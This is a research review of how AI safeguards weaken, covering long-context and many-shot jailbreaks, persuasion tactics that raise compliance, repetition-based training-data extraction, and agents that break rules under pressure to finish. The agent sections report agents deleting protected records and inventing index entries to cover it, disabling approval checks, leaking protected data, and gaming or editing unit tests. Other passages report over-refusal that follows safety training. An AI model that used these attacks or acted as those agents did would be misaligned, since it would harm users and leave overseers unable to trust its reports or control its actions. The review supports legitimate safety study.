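The models did much worse when they had to infer the harmful aim because no single part of the text stated it. On average, 55% of their responses were then safe even without filler, and 42% at 64,000 tokens. Most of the weakness came from having to infer the aim, and length added to it. GPT-oss-20b combined the pieces of similarly scattered harmless tasks almost perfectly, so difficulty combining information doesn't explain the result.

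Length can also raise or lower refusal rates. In *When Refusals Fail*, Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues (2025) gave agents harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 tokens of random padding. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's rate started at about 80% and fell to about 10% according to the paper's abstract, but only to about half its starting level according to the results section. GPT-5's rate stayed high throughout.

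The same padding made the agents worse at harmless tasks. GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40%, and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. The researchers suspect that something other than safety training caused some of the extra refusals. An agent that has lost track of its task may decline it, and that refusal would still be counted as caution.

### Many examples in one context

In *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) showed models hundreds of examples of an assistant answering requests it should have refused, followed by a new harmful request. A few examples had little effect, but with enough of them the models tended to continue the pattern. Dilution by harmless text cannot explain this, because the added examples are themselves harmful. Anthropic's summary of the work, *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024), attributes the effect to in-context learning, a model's ability to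 pick up a task from examples in its input without further training. Users rely on the same ability when they paste in three sample product descriptions and ask for a fourth.

The effect followed a power law, in which multiplying the number of examples by a given factor always divides some measured quantity by the same amount. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025), which found the pattern again in Llama 3.1 8B, used the negative log-likelihood of the harmful answer, a number that shrinks as the answer becomes more probable. Suppose, with invented figures, that this number equals 16 ÷ √n after n examples:

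| Examples (n) | Negative log-likelihood | Probability of the harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 1.8% |
| 64 | 2 | 13.5% |
| 256 | 1 | 36.8% |

If a defence changed the 16 in the formula to 32, the probability of the harmful answer would still reach 36.8%, but only after 1,024 examples. Similarly, when Anthropic trained a model to refuse inputs of this kind, the jailbreak needed more examples but eventually produced harmful answers.

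Checking and modifying the input before it reached the model worked better, and in one case cut the attack success rate from 61% to 2%. Anthropic could have prevented the jailbreak entirely by shortening the context window, but customers who need long inputs could no longer have used them. "Many-shot Jailbreaking" also found that larger models often needed fewer examples. This fits its explanation that the jailbreak works through in-context learning, which larger models tend to be better at. These results come from Claude 2.0 and other models of that period.

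In-context learning may be only part of the explanation. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested open Llama and Qwen models with different kinds of examples, in contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. Context length mattered more than the number of examples, their topic or whether they were harmful. Harmless examples often worked as well as harmful ones, and even meaningless filler weakened the Llama models' refusals.

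As the context grew longer, the success rate often peaked early, fell, and rose again near the model's limit. Most of these tests also included an instruction meant to undermine refusals. With an ordinary instruction, the models mostly resisted until the context was close to its limit. Kim and colleagues mainly showed that length can strengthen another attack. They provided less evidence that a user who simply pastes in a long document will get harmful answers.

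Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Mitigating Many-shot Jailbreak Attacks with One Single Demonstration* (2026) says earlier work did not explain the mechanism, and proposes that a long series of examples shifts the model's behaviour much as further training would. Its defence adds one fixed example of safe behaviour to the context and requires no retraining.

### Long conversations

Providers have also seen safeguards weaken when users are not trying to exploit them. OpenAI, writing about users in distress in *Helping people when they need it most* (26 August 2025), said that its safeguards were more reliable in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. In its example, ChatGPT correctly suggests a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages gives an answer that its safeguards should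 have prevented.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) measured such a decline under deliberate pressure. They tested three open models from OpenAI, Meta and Google on two harmful requests, one about specialised medical advice and one about weapons. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing the request, and a classifier judged every reply. Across the six combinations of model and request, the share of safe replies was 85–100% at the assistant's first reply, 38–61% at its sixth and 15–44% at its fifty-first.

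Salmani and Lewis suggest that the decline occurs because earlier concessions remain in the context and make further ones more likely. Because these rates are for a single reply, the decline is not explained by a persistent user getting more chances in a long conversation. The simulated user did not simply become more aggressive either, since the classifier rated more of the user's messages as safe as the conversations went on, while the assistant's replies kept getting worse. Salmani and Lewis also note that an innocent-looking follow-up can still pursue a harmful aim that came up earlier.

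The conversations continued after the first unsafe reply, so the safe rates late in the conversations reflect earlier failures as well as new ones. If a model gives in at its fourth reply and keeps elaborating, that one failure can lower the safe rate at every later point. The study used only two requests and had no human check on the classifier, so it demonstrates the effect but not how large it is in general.

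Safety can decline before a conversation is long enough for much dilution. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a test of medical safety in Japanese, the median safety score fell from about 9.5 on the first turn to 6.5 on the second and 5.5 on the third. Over so few turns, the user's follow-ups and the model's earlier concessions probably matter more than the amount of text.

OpenAI has since reported improvement. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), it estimated that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations that it had chosen because they were likely to go wrong. The estimate comes from OpenAI's own test and concerns self-harm and suicide, so it doesn't contradict the much lower figures from Salmani and Lewis. OpenAI was still working on the problem in May 2026, when *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations*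 (2026) announced updates for risks that emerge over time.

### Endless repetition

Repetition has also led a model to break a rule when the request itself gave it no reason to refuse. In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues reported in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* that when they asked ChatGPT to repeat a word endlessly, it sometimes stopped after a while and produced other text. Some of this text was memorised from its training data and included people's contact details. The researchers recovered more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages with about $200 of queries.

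The researchers attributed this to repetition, which they said pushed the model out of its trained role as a chat assistant and back towards the plain text prediction of pretraining. Dilution and a pattern of bad examples don't explain it, since the request contained no harmful words and no examples. The researchers informed OpenAI before publishing. In December 2023, the news site 404 Media reported that ChatGPT had begun to answer requests for endless repetition with a warning that they might violate its content policy or terms of use.

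Blocking requests for endless repetition stops a known way to extract memorised text, but the text remains in the model and another request might bring it out. The block also affects people who make these requests out of boredom and have no interest in training data.

### Many conditions at once

If a request sets two hundred formatting conditions, a refusal would break most of them. Under Wei and colleagues' account of competing objectives, this should make a model less likely to refuse, even if the request is fairly short. The length experiments described here did not vary the number of conditions, so they cannot confirm this prediction.

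*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) found that a single condition, requiring a letter as the answer, suppresses refusal on multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. One possible reason is that this format leaves no room to decline. If so, the type of condition may matter more than the number, since even two hundred rules about headings and commas would leave an assistant free to refuse.

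### When longer reasoning improves refusals

Zhao and colleagues set out to challenge the common expectation that models become safer as they reason for longer, but Fu and colleagues found support for it. In Fu and colleagues' hardest setting, GPT-oss-120b had to infer a harmful aim from 64,000 tokens of text. Its share of safe responses rose from 12% with low reasoning effort to 40% with medium and 63% with high. Without filler, the share rose from 72% to 92%. This may be because models recognise harm more often when they reason for longer. Judging by its written reasoning, a smaller model, GPT-oss-20b, missed the harm in 72.7% of cases with low effort and 13.0% with high effort.

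The two results are compatible because the models were reasoning about different things. In the tests by Fu and colleagues, the material the model had to work through contained the harmful aim, so more reasoning gave the model more opportunity to notice it. Zhao and colleagues had their models spend most of their reasoning on something unrelated, which made the harmful request less prominent. More reasoning probably makes a model more likely to refuse only when that reasoning is about the request, and less likely when it is about something else. Neither team tested this directly, which would require giving one model the same request and varying only the subject of its reasoning.

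The way researchers lengthen the reasoning also matters. In a pilot study on the open model s1-32B, Zhao and colleagues found that it complied with 27% of harmful requests when they cut its reasoning short, 51% when they left it alone and 80% when they asked it to reason at length. The prompt asking for long reasoning also gave the model a different instruction, so length may not explain the whole increase. When they changed the reasoning effort setting of GPT-5-mini, the attack succeeded on 36 of 50 requests with minimal effort, 38 with low and 34 with high. These differences are too small to show that effort made the model safer or less safe.

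Training a reasoning model for safety can help, but it can also make the model refuse more acceptable requests. Fu and colleagues tested two safety-trained versions of a small open model on requests whose harmful aims it had to infer. The original model responded safely 34% of the time, and the two versions did so 82% and 55% of the time, respectively. On a separate set of acceptable requests, over-refusal rose from 1.6% to 41.2% and 36.4%. A provider that fixed long-context failures this way would refuse more than a third of honest requests like those in that set.

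## Why do invented scenarios and social pressure work?

Assistants have to let context change their answers, because people with very different needs can ask the same question. A crime writer may want a believable poisoner, while a nurse may ask which dose of a medicine is dangerous because a patient has just taken too much. An assistant that ignored these explanations would fail both. But it usually can't check them, since true and false explanations both reach it as text.

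How much a claim should count depends on how much more often honest users make it than dishonest ones do. Suppose 1,000 people ask how to open a certain lock without a key, and 10 of them are burglars. If 495 honest people and one burglar say they are locked out, burglars make up 0.2% of those making the claim, compared with 1% of everyone who asks, so the claim is useful evidence of honesty. If all ten burglars learn that the claim works and start making it, their share rises to 2%, and the claim becomes weak evidence of dishonesty. Even then, an assistant that refused everyone who made the claim would turn away 495 honest people to stop ten burglars.

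### How users build a contrived request

A user can ask for a story or give the assistant a character to play, and make the forbidden material part of the scene. Sometimes the fiction makes the material harmless, as when a villain in a novel threatens another character. But if a character explains how to do something dangerous, and the explanation would work just as well outside the story, the fiction changes only how the request sounds.

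In a forced dilemma, such as the balloonist's story, the only choices are to break a rule or let something terrible happen. Because the user invented the situation, he was able to leave out a radio or anyone else who could give the balloonist a forecast. Real emergencies more often leave other ways to help.

Users can also claim authority by saying they are doctors or that someone important has approved the request. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents influence one another, defines an appeal to authority as citing credible experts or presenting a request as backed by legitimate higher-level rules. It does not count plain factual argument or accurate citation of rules as persuasion. To tell the two apart, an assistant would need to know whether the citation is accurate, which it often can't find out.

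Gradual escalation starts with a small, harmless request. The user then presents the real request as another step of the same kind. He doesn't have to lie, and much ordinary work proceeds the same way, from an outline to a chapter to a book. Each answer stays in the context, and Salmani and Lewis suggested that earlier concessions can make later ones more likely.

### Seven principles of persuasion

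*Call Me A Jerk* (Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seven principles that make people more likely to say yes also work on GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The psychologist Robert Cialdini, who is known for describing these principles, was one of the researchers. They used two requests that the model often refused: to call the user a jerk, and to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated local anaesthetic.

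For each principle, the researchers wrote a persuasive version of the request and a control version of similar length, tone and context. Two requests, seven principles and two versions made 28 combinations, and they ran each 1,000 times, for 28,000 conversations. GPT-4o mini also graded the replies as compliant or not, and the researchers checked a sample by hand. Average compliance rose from 33.3% with the controls to 72.0% with the persuasive versions.

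| Principle | Persuasive version compared with control | Insult: control → persuasive | Drug: control → persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | A famous AI developer, instead of a man with no knowledge of AI, had said the model would help | 31.9% → 72.4% | 4.7% → 95.2% |
| Commitment | The model had first granted a milder request, instead of receiving the main request at once | 18.8% → 100.0% | 0.7% → 100.0% |
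| Liking | The user praised the model instead of humans | 28.3% → 49.6% | 99.9% → 99.6% |
| Reciprocity | The user claimed to have put a lot of time, instead of a little, into helping the model | 12.2% → 22.5% | 85.4% → 92.3% |
| Scarcity | The model had very little time to help, instead of unlimited time | 13.2% → 85.1% | 47.9% → 77.0% |
| Social proof | Most other models, instead of a few, had complied | 90.4% → 95.8% | 1.0% → 17.5% |
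| Unity | The user said the model felt like family, instead of saying nothing about a bond | 2.1% → 46.5% | 29.6% → 54.2% |

Press coverage, including GeekWire's, singled out the authority results, in which compliance rose from about 5% to 95% for the drug request and from about 32% to 72% for the insult. The control replaced the famous name with an unknown one, but it also described the unknown man as ignorant about AI. His endorsement could have lowered compliance, making the famous name seem more effective than it was.

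The commitment control, a bare request with nobody vouching for the user, suggests otherwise. GPT-4o mini complied with it even less often than when the man who knew nothing about AI vouched for the user. The famous name therefore probably did make a large difference in these conversations.

The average is also a problem because compliance varied widely among the controls, from 0.7% to 99.9% for the same drug request. The highest rate came from the control for liking, in which the user praised humans and introduced the request as a chemistry question. Wording that the researchers hadn't meant to be persuasive changed the model's behaviour as much as any of the seven principles did. In the social proof control for the insult request, compliance reached 90.4% even though the user said that few models had complied, perhaps because he also said it was for a study and he didn't mind.

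These results are strong evidence that small changes in wording can overturn a refusal, but weaker evidence that the psychological principles were the cause, since each principle was tied to a particular set of words. Meincke and colleagues warn that minor variations might work less well and that their results don't rank the principles. A neutral control shared by all the conditions would make the comparison cleaner. *Obedience to Unsafe Clinical Instructions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2026) used one alongside six kinds of social pressure in a test of 20 models.

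The commitment result is also hard to interpret because the persuasive version contained an example of the model granting a similar request, while the control contained no earlier exchange. In-context learning could produce the same jump in compliance without anything like a wish to be consistent. Starting the control with an unrelated harmless request would help separate the two explanations.

Persuasion had a smaller effect when the researchers widened the test to include three more insults and two more drugs. In a pool of 70,000 conversations, it raised compliance by about 28 percentage points, compared with 39 in the main experiment. They also ran a pilot on GPT-4o, a larger model, with 49 combinations of request and principle. In 12, the model always complied, even with the control, and in 10 it never complied with either version. In the other 27, compliance rose from 23% to 33%.

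### Do newer models resist?

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) went on to test newer reasoning models in *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*. They asked Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash how to make six controlled substances. Across 126,000 conversations, the models complied with 35.3% of the control requests and 51.3% of the persuasive versions.

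Commitment again had the largest effect, raising compliance from 47% to 83%, followed by unity, which raised it from 23% to 45%. Social proof raised it from 57% to 76%. Authority had a large effect on GPT-4o mini but added only ten points here, from 25% to 35%. Scarcity added nine points, and liking and reciprocity seven each. Persuasion increased compliance in all 21 combinations of model and principle, although two of the increases were not statistically significant.

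Dolan (2026) explains in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* that the 51.3% rate includes partial compliance, in which a model gave some chemical steps but withheld details such as quantities or temperatures. The rate is therefore not the share of conversations in which a model gave a full recipe. A language model graded the replies, and its scores correlated strongly with those of two human raters, at about 0.73. The researchers chose substances for which the models neither always refused nor always complied. This made any effect of persuasion easier to see, but the compliance rates don't apply to dangerous requests in general.

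The 16-point increase is much smaller than the 39-point increase for GPT-4o mini. Meincke and colleagues attribute this partly to reasoning models being more resistant, but the requests, prompts and grading scale also changed. They also argue that the weakness must lie below the level of explicit reasoning, because persuasion worked even with reasoning turned on. The experiment doesn't establish that, since it didn't test the same models with reasoning turned off. All three were also smaller, faster models from their providers' families, so larger models in those families may respond differently.

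Newer models sometimes detected these tactics, and one wrote in its reasoning that the user was trying to butter it up. Two of the researchers told Dolan that compliance drops sharply when a model detects a tactic, so they had to make their appeals subtler. The final experiment therefore measures the effect of carefully written appeals. A user who tries obvious flattery might do worse than one who simply asks.

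### Is it really persuasion?

One objection to the word "persuasion" is that it implies human feelings that a program doesn't have. A person who returns a favour may feel grateful or indebted, but a model could respond to the same words only because similar words preceded agreement in its training text. If so, the experiments have found a statistical pattern, and "persuasion" is a misleading name for it.

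Meincke and colleagues state that AI systems lack human consciousness and subjective experience. They use the word "parahuman" for behaviour that resembles human behaviour, without making any claim about feelings. The model acts "as if" flattery worked on it. Their explanation is statistical. In human writing, compliance often follows an expert's credentials or a favour, and a model trained on that writing learns the sequence. Training on human preferences may then strengthen the pattern.

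They reply that psychology is still useful because it predicts which words will matter. The 2026 results support this, since unrelated changes in wording would probably have lowered compliance in some of the 21 combinations. The support is limited because the three models received the same kinds of appeals, which the researchers had adjusted during testing.

The researchers also told Dolan that a model was more likely to do something if people in a survey had said it should, but that a survey of AIs had no effect. This would fit a pattern learned from human writing. In the 2025 experiment, though, the social-proof appeal that cited other AI models still raised compliance with the insult request by about five points.

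"Persuasion" is a harmless label for requests that use these principles, but it is misleading if readers expect a model to respond as a person would. Praising GPT-4o mini had no effect on the drug request because the model already complied almost every time. Its compliance rate depended far more on phrases that few people would find persuasive.

Social pressure can also be simpler than any of the seven principles. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies risks from advanced AI, has found that models tend to agree with users who state an opinion, which is a form of sycophancy. A user who insists that a rule is pointless might benefit from this tendency, but a model can agree with him and still follow the rule.

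### Wording and likely outcome

Invented scenarios would be especially effective if models judged requests by how they sound and paid little attention to what the answers would do. Wu, Quan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Read the Scene, Not the Script* that models do judge requests this way, and that this "consequence-blindness" causes both jailbreaks and over-refusal. Such a model might refuse to explain how to kill a Python process, which just means stopping a computer program, because the request sounds violent. It might also explain how to rob a bank in a video game, even though the answer could work in a real bank.

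To test this, the researchers built 150 groups of four requests. Each request combined an alarming or mild background sentence with a question whose answer was harmful or harmless, and each group covered all four combinations. They tested 12 open models and used GPT-4o to grade the replies.

The models answered between 17% and 84% of the harmful questions with mild backgrounds and refused between 5% and 65% of the harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. Models that made fewer mistakes of one kind tended to make more of the other.

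However, the likely outcome of a request affected these models more than its wording did, although they still misjudged many requests. All 12 models refused harmful questions with mild backgrounds more often than harmless questions with alarming backgrounds. A model that judged by wording alone would do the opposite. GPT-OSS-20B refused about 83% of the harmful questions and 46% of the harmless ones. Even Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which refused harmless questions most often, refused 82% and 65% respectively.

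Wu and colleagues also tested whether telling a model to consider consequences would help. Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, complied with 72.8% of harmful requests that had been reworded to sound more acceptable. A general instruction to be safe cut this to 35.0%, and an instruction about consequences cut it to 27.0%. The instruction about consequences had no clear advantage against two other attacks, which add odd strings of text instead of changing what the request appears to be about. This fits the idea that judging by wording makes a model vulnerable to disguised requests in particular.

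Both instructions also made the model more cautious with harmless requests that contained alarming words. It fulfilled 65.6% of them without any added instruction, 45.7% with the safety instruction and 50.0% with the one about consequences. Training worked better than instructions. After training on 4,000 examples of reasoning about consequences, the model fulfilled 70.6% of the harmless requests and only 35.3% of the reworded harmful ones. Training on ordinary safety reasoning, using the same pool of requests, resulted in 68.4% and 42.2%, so most of the improvement didn't depend on reasoning about consequences.

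### Evidence from real crimes

In *Large language models' complicit responses to illicit instructions across socio-legal contexts*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) used court records to make more realistic requests. Their benchmark, EVIL, contains 5,747 requests covering 269 types of offence. They took first-person accounts from Chinese and American judgments and added a question with an illicit intent, such as getting help with a crime or finding an excuse for one. A language model then followed fixed rules to decide whether each of ten models had helped.

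Most of the models helped with more than a quarter of the requests. GPT-4o avoided helping in only about 57% of cases for both countries, while Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided it in 82% of the Chinese cases and 67% of the American ones. Providers have since replaced many of these models, so the rates may not hold for current assistants. The users also made little effort to disguise what they wanted, so the models often helped without any elaborate contrivance.

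The models were more willing to help with non-violent offences, such as illegal gambling, than with violent ones. In the Chinese cases, they also refused more often when the crime carried a longer sentence. Models would behave this way whether they reacted to alarming words or judged outcomes, since violent crimes usually involve more of those words and also tend to do more harm.

The models also gave more help to users who wanted a deceptive defence for a crime than to users who wanted to carry one out. Wang and colleagues call the first kind of request "deceptive justification". The term refers to misleading other people about one's crime, not to telling the model a false story, so the result isn't evidence about pretexts.

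Changing only who the user is provides a better test of surface cues. In the American cases, GPT-4o and o3-mini were more likely to help when the request described the user as non-White, though the user's race doesn't change the effects of the crime. Wang and colleagues' 2025 preprint estimated the difference at about 3 to 7 percentage points for GPT-4o and 2 to 5 for o3-mini. Irrelevant details clearly can affect whether a model refuses. But GPT-4o helped with about 43% of the original requests, so this difference explains only a small part of the problem.

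### When the context is a warning

Context should sometimes make an assistant less willing to help. In March 2026, the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN published a test of ten popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and DeepSeek. The researchers posed as 13-year-old boys when creating accounts and ran 18 scenarios in late 2025, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The invented users appeared to be planning attacks such as school shootings, religious bombings and assassinations.

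Testers gave the chatbots clues to the user's intentions, including racist remarks and terms from misogynist online groups, before asking about targets or weapons. ASIS, an association of security professionals, reported that eight of the ten chatbots helped in more than half of their responses. Perplexity helped in 100% and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and Snapchat's My AI refused more than half of the time, and Claude discouraged the user in 76% of its responses.

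In one conversation, a user expressed hatred of women, asked how to punish them, and then requested a map of a specific high school and a nearby place to buy a gun. Meta's model recommended shops and shooting ranges, according to the Irish Examiner's *‘Happy (and safe) shooting!’*. Meta said it had strong protections and had taken immediate steps to fix the problem.

Gizmodo cautioned that the findings seemed limited in scope and statistical rigour. With 18 scenarios, a few unusual ones could change a chatbot's score considerably. The percentages also don't measure how much the warning signs mattered. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same questions without the hateful remarks and see whether the chatbots helped even more often.

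The CCDH test also shows a weakness in how Wu and colleagues separated wording from outcome. They treated the user's stated intent as part of the background and judged the outcome by the question alone. By that standard, a chatbot that withheld a school map from a hateful user could be counted as over-refusing, because a map is normally harmless. But the likely outcome of providing the map depends on what this user plans to do with it, so an assistant can't judge that outcome without weighing what he has said about himself, even though he may have made it up.

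## What happens when a task cannot be done within the rules?

An ordinary task can lead an agent to break a rule if the agent can't finish it any other way, even when nobody flatters it, lies to it or invents an emergency. In one task from *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, for example, the agent must get a record store under a size limit but can do so only by deleting records under a legal hold. It should stop without deleting them and report that it can't reach the limit within the rules.

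Lee and colleagues allowed this option in all three of their tasks, so no agent had to break a rule. They measured how often agents broke one anyway, and tested whether the rate depended on instructions to persist or on how closely the user followed the work.

### Telling an agent to keep going

Developers tell agents to persist because it improves their results on long tasks. Lee and colleagues cite a guide in which OpenAI reports that a set of reminders, including one to keep going until the query is resolved, improved results on an internal coding test by close to 20%. In their own tests on ten hard optimisation problems, open-weights models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, submitted a valid solution in 78.9% of runs with persistence instructions and 60.0% without them.

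In the office tasks, each agent worked in a fresh copy of a computer system with files, a database and a command line. The researchers compared six conditions, two of which had no user after the opening instruction. In one of these two, the agent ran on standard agent software. In the other, the researchers added an instruction not to leave the task unfinished and sent a reminder, up to six times, whenever the agent tried to stop before reaching the goal.

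The other four conditions kept the persistence instructions and added a scripted user, who had a turn each time the agent completed a step of its plan or tried to stop. Depending on the condition, the user said nothing, told the agent to continue, said he trusted it to handle the job, or asked whether it was confident in what it had just done and why. None of these replies mentioned the rules or the details of the task.

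Four models each attempted the three tasks 16 times under each of the six conditions, for 288 runs per model. Computer programs then checked whether a protected record was gone, a deployment had happened without approval, or a barred customer's details had reached the partner. Because no language model graded the runs, a persuasive excuse from the agent couldn't affect the result.

| Condition | Violations, three open-weights models | Violations, one commercial model |
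|---|---|---|
| No user, standard software | 38.9% | 0.0% |
| No user, told to persist | 68.8% | 27.1% |
| Told to persist, silent user | 47.2% | 16.7% |
| Told to persist, user says to continue | 48.6% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, user expresses trust | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Told to persist, user asks for reasons | 41.7% | 2.1% |

When there was no user, violations in the open-weights models rose from 56 of 144 runs without the persistence instructions to 99 of 144 with them. The instructions are the likely cause, since nothing else differed between the two conditions. In the commercial model, GPT-5.6 Luna, violations rose from 0 to 13 of 48 runs.

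The commercial model's average combines very different results across tasks. It broke the rule in 11 of 16 runs with the record store, but only twice in the other tasks. It never deployed software without approval under any condition, while the open-weights models did so in 47 of 48 runs when told to persist without a user. So a model that reliably follows one kind of rule may still break another.

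The standard software already told every agent to keep working until the task was complete. The lower rates therefore came from agents already under some pressure to finish, and the experiment measured the effect of adding more.

The violations were clear. Some agents switched off the deployment approval check, although only the release manager was allowed to do so, according to the file that controlled it. In the record store, one agent deleted the protected files, then restored their index entries with invented details. Others raised the store's size limit, which satisfied the size check without making the store smaller.

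### What the user's replies change

The clearest evidence about oversight is that the open-weights models broke a rule in 65.3% of runs with the trusting user and 41.7% with the questioning one. The agents had the same persistence instructions and checkpoints in both cases. The gap was wider in the record store, at 66.7% and 20.8%. Questions made no difference when the agent had to send the customer list, where both rates were 33.3%.

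Lee and colleagues group the silent, assenting and trusting users together as "quiet" and report an average violation rate of 53.7% for the group. Violation rates with the silent and assenting users were within seven percentage points of those with the questioning user, so the trusting user accounts for most of the gap between the quiet group and the questioning user. One model, gpt-oss-20b, broke slightly fewer rules with the silent user than with the questioning one. The study therefore provides stronger evidence for the risk of blanket trust than for the risk of silence.

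Comparisons with the conditions that had no user are less certain, because every run with a user also included a pause for approval before the agent first changed a file or database. When the user was silent, the agent received only a note that there was no response, yet violations were about 22 points lower than when it worked alone with the same persistence instructions. The pause and the interruptions may each have caused some of that reduction.

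Blanket trust is a realistic condition to test. Lee and colleagues cite Anthropic data in which new users let an agent proceed with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40%. Asking agents for reasons did not measurably lower their performance. On the optimisation problems, they scored 76.5 with a questioning user and an average of 76.0 with the other three.

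Since few people will question an agent at every step, the researchers also tried telling it to keep a running file of what it was doing, why, and what each decision was based on. With persistence instructions and no user, this cut violations from 51.4% to 35.4% across two of the open-weights models and the commercial one. With a user who questioned the agent, violations for the same three models fell to 25.0%.

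The effect of documentation varied greatly between models. The commercial model's violation rate fell from 27.1% to 2.1%, as low as with a questioning user. The rate for gpt-oss-20b stayed at 54.2% although it wrote the notes in all 48 runs, so an agent can evidently record its reasons without changing its decisions. Documentation seemed most useful where oversight was weakest. In the record store, it cut the violation rate of two open-weights models from 65.6% to 31.2% with the trusting user, but only from 12.5% to 6.2% with the questioning one.

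The scripted users sent stock phrases and could not notice a problem, change their minds or explain what they wanted. A real manager who asked "why?" might understand the answer and call off the deletion, or might accept a bad answer and make things worse. The study also tested only three tasks and one commercial model, so its rates don't describe agents in general.

Instructions are only one source of persistence. Lee and colleagues cite the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test that may have included impossible tasks. They attribute the agents' persistence to training and do not claim that it is the same as persistence that comes from instructions.

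### A pressing supervisor, colleagues and memory

In the office tasks, the user never asked for a violation. *Workerville* (Luo, Mao and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when the people and information around an agent push it towards one. It ran six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, through 210 simulated workplace tasks, each in 16 versions. The job stayed the same across versions, but the supervisor, the agent's colleagues and its long-term memory could each be protective, neutral or harmful.

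A harmful supervisor demanded immediate progress. Harmful colleagues, who were also AI agents, treated shortcuts as normal. A harmful memory might record that earlier teams had acted first and sought approval afterwards. Only the agent being tested could use tools, so the others could influence the outcome only through what they wrote.

The table below gives the average rate at which the six models disclosed protected information. The last column gives the rate expected if the effects simply added up, which is the neutral rate plus the separate effect of each harmful influence.

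| Harmful influences | Measured rate | Rate if effects added up |
|---|---|---|
| None (all neutral) | 16.5% | – |
| Supervisor | 51.7% | – |
| Colleagues | 23.4% | – |
| Memory | 40.9% | – |
| Supervisor and colleagues | 63.6% | 58.6% |
| Supervisor and memory | 58.9% | 76.1% |
| Colleagues and memory | 60.2% | 47.8% |
| All three | 52.3% | 83.0% |

The supervisor alone raised disclosure by about 35 percentage points, compared with 24 for memory and 7 for colleagues. Luo and colleagues emphasise a figure of 46.8 points for the supervisor, but that comes from comparing a harmful supervisor with a supportive one, so it combines the harm done by pressure with the protection that support provides.

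Besides hurrying the agent, the harmful supervisor could tell it to disclose restricted material or to act before anyone had approved the action. These direct orders may have caused much of the increase, and the experiment doesn't separate their effect from that of urgency. The office tasks are better evidence about pressure to finish, because the users there never asked for the forbidden action.

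Colleagues mattered much more when the possible violation was a destructive operation, such as moving money or changing live data without authority. The violation rate was about 19% under neutral conditions and about 52% with harmful colleagues alone, roughly the same as with a harmful supervisor. In one task, an agent running on Qwen 3.5 Plus had to coordinate the release of documents without revealing internal notes. When its colleagues warned against shortcuts, it sent brief status updates and waited for approval. When they recommended a shortcut, the agent used it five times, sent protected material to outsiders and transferred funds, while claiming to preserve the controls.

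### Why the pressures did not add up

Part of the explanation is that an agent can disclose the same information for more than one reason. If a task already goes wrong under a harmful supervisor, a harmful memory can't make it go wrong again in the same run. Suppose that each influence independently spoils a fixed share of the runs that would otherwise be safe. The supervisor leaves 48.3% of runs safe. Among runs that are safe under neutral conditions, colleagues leave 91.7% safe and memory leaves 70.8%. All three together would then leave

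0.483 × 0.917 × 0.708 ≈ 0.314,

or about 31% of runs safe, so the violation rate would be 69% instead of 83%. The measured rate was still much lower, at 52.3%.

Overlap also can't explain why adding a third harmful influence made the agents safer. Compared with all three influences together, every pair produced more disclosures, more destructive operations, and more work that the agent quietly left incomplete or misreported. Under the simple model, adding an influence could make little difference, but it could never reduce violations.

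Luo and colleagues suggest "contextual saturation" as a possible interpretation, which they did not test. In this account, another message of the same kind adds little pressure and may introduce repetition or conflict. Another possibility is that an agent becomes suspicious when its supervisor, its colleagues and its memory all recommend the same misconduct. Meincke and colleagues observed something similar when their models detected a persuasion tactic, but nobody has checked whether it happened here.

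Another result fits neither explanation well. When Luo and colleagues gave agents with a harmful memory a supportive supervisor and protective colleagues, disclosures rose from 42.4% to 52.0%. This comparison covers only 768 of the 1,092 pairings of a model with a relevant task, and they ran each version once. The supervisor and memory each raised disclosure in all six models, so their separate effects are more dependable. Harmful colleagues raised it in five models but lowered it in Claude Sonnet 4.6.

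These rates might differ with reasoning mode turned on, since five of the six models ran with it off. A language model graded the runs and matched human labels in 95% to 98% of test cases, so grader error is unlikely to explain the larger effects, though it could matter for the smaller ones.

### Programming tasks that nobody can pass

Programming offers a more exact way to build an impossible task. Developers check code with unit tests, small programs that run the code and compare its output with the expected result. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) alters these tests so that they contradict the written task. For example, the task might be to write a function that recognises prime numbers, while a test passes only if the function reports that 7 is not prime. Correct code fails this test, so any agent that passes must have broken its instructions.

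The researchers told agents to follow the written task and not to change the tests. GPT-5 still cheated on 76% of the tasks based on real software projects when a single test was wrong, and on 54% when two tests contradicted each other. On short programming puzzles with a single wrong test, it cheated on only 2.9%. The agents sometimes edited the tests, but they also found ways to defeat the purpose of the ban without breaking it. One wrote code whose output counted as equal to anything a test compared it with. Another justified a wrong result as "backward compatibility", and a second model checking for cheating accepted the excuse.

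Cheating depended heavily on the instructions. On the puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated 92% of the time with loosely worded instructions. That fell to 1% when the researchers told it to stop and explain why if a test was flawed, and not to tailor the code to pass. With the same instructions, o3 cheated 33% of the time. When the researchers only removed the phrase "pass all tests", both models still cheated more than 85% of the time.

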